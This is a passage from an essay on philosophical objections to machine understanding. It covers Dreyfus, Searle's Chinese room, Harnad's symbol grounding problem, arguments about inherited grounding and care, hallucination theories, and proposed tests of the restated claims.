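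Despite this reversal, bodies still matter for physical skill. RT-2 needed 130,000 recordings from a real robot to move its gripper at all. OpenAI presented GPT-6.2 Astra as a general model, but Playground suggests that AI companies may have been training their newest models specifically to control robots. Astra is much better at controlling robots than its programming ability would predict, whereas in earlier language models the two abilities were closely correlated. Playground says that public results can't settle the question. If Playground is right, even the language models got part of their physical skill from practice with real or simulated robots rather than from reading.

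## Do the objections survive as claims about understanding?

A critic can accept that language models converse, solve mathematical problems and direct robots, and still deny that they understand what they are doing. On this view, a model uses words such as "thirst" and "danger" correctly, but they mean nothing to it because it has no body, no needs and nothing to lose. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), the field "remains deeply divided" about whether models understand what they read and write.

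### Is this what the critics originally said?

Kapor, by contrast, bet that a machine would fail a test, and gave its lack of human experience as the reason. If a machine passes, he can't win the bet by arguing that it didn't really understand the questions.

Dreyfus used claims about understanding to explain performance. He thought people cope with everyday situations because they understand them, and that programs would keep failing because they don't. If a machine stops failing, either it has come to understand without a body or good performance doesn't require understanding. A critic who now says that models perform without understanding has accepted the second possibility, and so can no longer rely on Dreyfus's best evidence that programs lacked something important, which was that they failed.

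*What ChatGPT Still Can't Do (But We Might Do With It)* (Martin and Williams, 2025) shows that people have exaggerated what Dreyfus predicted about chess. He wrote in a 1965 report that one particular program had lost to a ten-year-old in 1960. In 1997 Newsweek claimed he had said that no computer would ever beat a ten-year-old. He also granted that a computer can in principle solve any problem whose data and rules are explicit, which includes chess. But a table in the 1965 report lists chess among the "uncomputable games".

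Martin and Williams think Dreyfus called chess uncomputable because he had overlooked an option. A program can't go through all of the at least 10^120 possible games. Chess also has no known shortcut like the formula that a computer exhibited in 1951 used to win at nim without looking ahead. (In nim, players take turns removing matches from rows.) The remaining option seemed to be experts' rules of thumb, but Dreyfus thought experts could not put what they knew into rules.

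Deep Blue also used records of 700,000 grandmaster games. In positions that had occurred in those games, it favored moves that strong players had often chosen and that had led to wins, and sometimes it played such a move without looking ahead. Martin and Williams regard the records as a deposit of human intelligence, and ChatGPT as a later use of the same idea. The comparison is loose, because a collection of games helps only with positions that somebody has reached before, whereas a language model can answer new questions. But Dreyfus did miss what the two systems have in common, that a machine can get know-how from records of what people did without anyone having to explain it.

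They suspect he would have taken a "mischievous delight" in ChatGPT's failures, including its inability to learn from its mistakes, but would have had to revise his critique. They add that deductive logic doesn't seem to be what ChatGPT does best. That may have been true of the versions they tried, but AI systems have since proved famous conjectures.

### The symbol grounding problem

The idea that a machine could use language without understanding it is older than language models. In 1980 the philosopher John Searle imagined a person who knows no Chinese sitting in a room with a rule book. People outside pass in questions in Chinese. The person looks up the shapes, follows the rules and passes out answers that would convince a Chinese speaker, but doesn't understand a word of them. Searle concluded that a computer running the same program wouldn't understand Chinese either.

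The symbols in Searle's room mean something to the people outside. In 1990 the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad asked how they could mean something to the system itself, and not just be "parasitic on the meanings in our heads", a phrase that *An Essay concerning machine understanding* (2024) quotes. He called this the *symbol grounding problem* and illustrated it with a learner of Chinese who has only a Chinese dictionary.

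*Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) describes Harnad's proposed solution to the problem. A system first learns through its senses to tell things apart and sort them into categories. The names of these categories become its elementary symbols, and it can build the rest by combining them. For example, someone who can recognize horses and stripes can learn what a zebra is from the description "striped horse" alone. So Harnad required direct experience only for the elementary symbols, not for everything a person talks about.

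Harnad's original target was symbolic AI, as *The Vector Grounding Problem* points out, whereas Searle meant his argument to cover neural networks too. But in *Language Writ Large* (2024), Harnad says ChatGPT doesn't understand either, although he is surprised by what it can do and admits nobody knows how it does it. He distinguishes two versions of the Turing test. A machine passes T2 if nobody can tell its conversation from a person's. To pass T3, it must also deal with the physical world as a person does, and its words must fit what it senses and does. In Harnad's view, Searle's argument works only against T2. Searle could carry out a conversation program by hand without understanding Chinese, but following instructions could not turn him into a robot that sees and moves.

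T3 is an observable standard, and no machine is close to meeting it, but it is an odd requirement for understanding a sentence. Madeleine, the blind woman who had never used her hands, would have failed much of it when Sacks met her, yet nobody doubts that she understood the books people read to her. Harnad could lower the standard for her because she could hear and feel, but he would then have to say how much sensing is enough and whether a model's camera input counts as sensing. He also holds that understanding feels like something, and accepts that no test of behavior can detect the feeling.

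### Can a model inherit its grounding?

People write that a pan was too hot to hold because they or someone they know has burned a hand. A model trained on their sentences has never touched a pan, but the bodily experience of millions of writers shaped the text it learned from. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) argues that a model's words have meanings because the patterns in which words occur together are related to the patterns in which things occur together.

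In *Going Whole Hog* (2025), the philosophers Cappelen and Dever point out that people constantly talk about things they have never encountered. Neither has been to the Tianzi mountains in China, yet both can ask questions and write about them. Someone can even talk about the logician Kurt Gödel while being completely wrong about who he was. On a widely held theory, the name refers to Gödel because a chain of speakers connects it to him. If such a chain is enough for people, Cappelen and Dever see no reason why text can't provide one for a model.

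This argument is convincing for names but less so for ordinary words. Cappelen and Dever have presumably seen other mountains, so they had experience of their own to start from, as Harnad requires. A model trained only on text depends on other people's experience for every word it uses.

Floridi and colleagues accept that models benefit from grounded text, but answer that "inheritance is not possession". They argue that a model learns that people write "Paris is the capital of France", not that Paris is the capital, and that the person who reads its answer supplies the meaning. They don't deny that the model can use the sentence to answer other questions and draw conclusions. Their case therefore depends on the premise that using a sentence in these ways doesn't amount to meaning without experience and responsibility for what one asserts. Anyone who believes in inherited grounding will reject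 that premise.

They also deny that cameras or robot bodies have solved the problem, because a robot still processes representations of what its sensors detect. But the human eye also sends the brain coded signals, so they need another reason why nerve impulses put a person in touch with the world and a robot's signals don't. They mention the richness of human experience and people's ability to take responsibility for their claims. They leave open whether a future robot could qualify, but they don't say what it would have to do, so nobody could tell whether one had qualified.

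A well-known argument against inherited grounding did include a prediction about performance. In 2020 the linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller imagined a clever octopus that taps an undersea cable between two English speakers on separate islands. It learns to predict their replies and eventually takes the place of one of them. Then a bear attacks the other, who has only some sticks and asks how to make a weapon. The octopus cannot help because it does not know what bears and sticks are.

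Current chatbots give sensible advice about using sticks against a bear. They have been trained on survival guides, though, while the octopus in Bender and Koller's story had heard only two people chatting. But Bender and Koller drew a conclusion about text in general, and their story supports at most the weaker claim that a small amount of text isn't enough.

Some philosophers and computer scientists avoid an all-or-nothing answer. *Understanding AI* (2024) treats grounding as a matter of degree, with functional, social and causal kinds, and concludes that models understand language in an elementary sense. *A Primer on Computational Semantics for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) says that models understand abstractly but miss deeper meanings because they lack experiences such as the relief of drinking when thirsty. That seems plausible, but it is a modest claim, since an obstetrician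 who has never given birth also lacks a relevant experience and can still be the best person to ask about childbirth.

### Relevance without care

Dreyfus's philosophical successors are less interested in whether a model's words refer to things than in whether anything matters to it. In *The Metaphysics We Train*, the data scientist Shakeri (2026) accepts that machines now do much of what Dreyfus doubted they could. He agrees, for example, that a language model's attention mechanism can pick out what is relevant without an endless series of rules, but says it does so by multiplying lists of numbers, "rather than caring about it". He wants to ask what a machine is doing when it does a task, instead of whether it can do the task.

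Care, in Heidegger's sense, is the concern with one's own life that makes some things matter more than others, partly because life ends and people can't try everything. When a program learns a game by trial and error, "death" only ends one attempt before the program starts another. Shakeri also distinguishes uncertainty from ambiguity. A model can give one interpretation a probability of 60 percent and another 40 percent, but he thinks it cannot recognize that some choices call for commitment instead of calculation.

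He says the lack of care explains certain failures. A manager who uses staff-scheduling software may feel that something is wrong even while the figures improve, and so question the goal. A hospital program told to cut costs will deny treatment to expensive patients without ever questioning the instruction.

This is a good description of a program with one number to minimize, but a weak argument about language models. A current chatbot asked to write such a rule for a hospital is likely to object that it would harm the sickest patients. Shakeri could reply that the chatbot is reproducing objections that people have written. But if the chatbot's objection is no evidence of care, the lack of one doesn't show that care is missing. Shakeri also says that the difference between caring and calculating is not a gap in capability that better algorithms could close, so failures that better algorithms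 may remove are weak evidence for his view.

Ackermann and Emanuilov (2025) make a riskier claim in *How Large Language Models are Designed to Hallucinate*. They argue that models hallucinate, or make fluent false statements, because they have no world in Heidegger's sense, meaning a setting in which things have uses and events have an order. If someone asks how Galileo's lessons influenced Aristotle, a model may invent an influence because both names are closely associated with astronomy and philosophy, even though Aristotle lived about 1,900 years earlier. The same model often gives the right dates when asked for them directly. Ackermann and Emanuilov infer that time constrains whatever people think about, whereas for a model dates are just another set of associations.

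They predict that hallucinations will cluster where people rely on a sense of time, mood, practical use or historical circumstances, and illustrate this with seven answers from GPT-4. In one, GPT-4 was told that a flashlight is in the drawer and the batteries are on the shelf, and it put the flashlight on the shelf. In another, a man who has forgotten his umbrella takes sunscreen because heavy rain is forecast.

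Ackermann and Emanuilov call their predictions falsifiable, which is more than most philosophical accounts offer. But seven selected answers don't show how often GPT-4 made such mistakes, or whether it made more of them in these areas than elsewhere. The best models of late 2026 also got nearly all of Google DeepMind's elementary questions right.

Ackermann and Emanuilov reply that search tools, human feedback and similar additions can only hide the underlying defect, and they would prefer to test models without them. Such tests would be worth running, but if every improvement in a finished system is treated as hiding the defect, no improvement can be evidence against the theory.

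In 2025 researchers at OpenAI offered a simpler explanation, arguing that models make things up largely because training and tests reward a lucky guess and give no credit for "I don't know". Ackermann and Emanuilov partly agree, since they also blame training that penalizes hesitation. If developers could nearly eliminate hallucinations by changing the rewards, in a model that still had no body and nothing at stake, the lack of a world would not have been the main cause.

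People also produce plausible falsehoods. After studying a list that includes "bed", "rest" and "tired", many confidently remember seeing "sleep", which wasn't on it. In *Deflating Deflationism* (2025), Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues compare this with some of the falsehoods that models produce. Having a body and living in the world therefore don't reliably prevent this kind of error.

### Is good performance evidence of understanding?

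Functionalists have the quickest reply to all these critics. They hold that a mental state is whatever plays a certain role. If understanding a warning consists in drawing the right conclusions from it, explaining it and acting on it, then anything that does all this understands the warning. Searle and Harnad reject this definition of understanding.

Cappelen and Dever insist that they are not functionalists. They treat behavior as evidence of understanding, just as finding Jones beside a corpse with a knife in his hand is evidence that he is the murderer. Jones might be innocent, but the mere possibility is no reason to doubt his guilt. They argue that Searle's room likewise shows only that good answers could be misleading. In their view, people can see that ChatGPT answers their questions, so they should conclude that it understands them. From this, Cappelen and Dever infer that it also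 has knowledge, beliefs and goals.

Cappelen and Dever are right that a bare possibility proves little, but the strength of evidence depends on how it was produced. If Jones is an actor on a film set, the knife and the body are not evidence of a killing. Developers trained language models to produce text like that of people who understand, so some signs of understanding would appear whether or not the models understood. Cappelen and Dever also rely heavily on the impressions of hundreds of millions of users. Yet in Jones and Bergen's experiment, almost a quarter of the judges mistook even ELIZA for the human.

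Arguments that try to explain away a model's apparent understanding have problems too. Some are based on failures. If a model solves a puzzle but fails when a detail changes, it may never have understood the puzzle. Grzankowski and colleagues accept that such a failure can lower one's confidence in the model's understanding, but the failure may have another cause. Models used to miscount the letter "r" in "strawberry" because they receive words in chunks and not letter by letter, which is more a problem of perception than of reasoning.

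Other critics argue that models don't understand because they only predict the next word or multiply matrices. But a brain can also be described as cells exchanging signals, and few people conclude from this that brains don't think. Predicting the next word can also require reasoning, as when the text is "All men are mortal, Socrates is a man, therefore Socrates is". Hussain, Mata and Wulff (2025), in *A rebuttal of two common deflationary stances against LLM cognition*, similarly argue that calling models "just next-token predictors" doesn't show that they lack cognition.

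Grzankowski and colleagues think this kind of argument works better against reports of feelings. A model trained on countless descriptions of pain could produce more of them whether or not it felt anything. They therefore hold that it can be reasonable to say a model knows or believes something, in an undemanding sense of those words, but they remain cautious about consciousness. They also note that researchers still dispute whether consciousness requires a body.

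Much of what people ordinarily mean by "understanding" is observable, such as explaining a warning and applying it to a new case, and models now do a lot of it. The objections now apply mainly to feeling and caring.

### What could count against the restated claim?

A claim about understanding that is compatible with any performance may still be true, but no one can use it to predict what machines will fail to do. Such predictions made the objections important to forecasters around 2000.

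To make the claim testable, a critic has to say what caring about things, or living among them, enables someone to do. One candidate is learning continually from one's own experience, which current systems do poorly. Developers usually fix a model's parameters before releasing it, so afterward it can learn only from its prompt, including any notes it has kept. In Artificial Analysis's robot test, models could carry over notes and code from practice, but the scores don't show how much this helped, and five practice episodes provide far less experience than a year in a job.

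Models' weakness at learning from their work may have a technical cause. Training a network on new material tends to erase some of what it learned before, which makes constant updating risky. If a software fix let models learn from their work as a good employee does, the claim that such learning requires a body or real stakes would be wrong. The claim would gain support if models could store a full record of their work and still couldn't pick out the lessons that mattered.

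Another candidate is acting well in situations unlike anything people have written about. The recent mathematical proofs are strong evidence that models can go beyond what people have written, though a defender of Dreyfus can reply that mathematics doesn't require a body. The best AI systems also roughly match professionals at forecasting, which is about the everyday world. But when models tried to invent a new way of training AI, they fell far short of human researchers.

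It is hard to say how new a situation has to be, which Grzankowski and colleagues call a "murky theoretical question". Changing the names in an old puzzle is clearly not enough, but a situation unlike anything in human life would baffle people too. A practical solution would be to invent a household tool or a social custom, keep every description of it off the internet, and compare how well people and models handle it in the first hour.

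The claim about care needs a different experiment. Engineers could build two robots with the same model and the same training, except that one has to keep itself charged and suffers permanent damage when it makes mistakes. If that robot became better than the other at noticing what matters to the people around it, and not just to its own survival, Dreyfus's view would gain support. If it had no advantage, Shakeri could still say that the robot doesn't care about a low battery and only registers it as a number, but he would then have to say what real care makes people do that a robot responding to the number would not.
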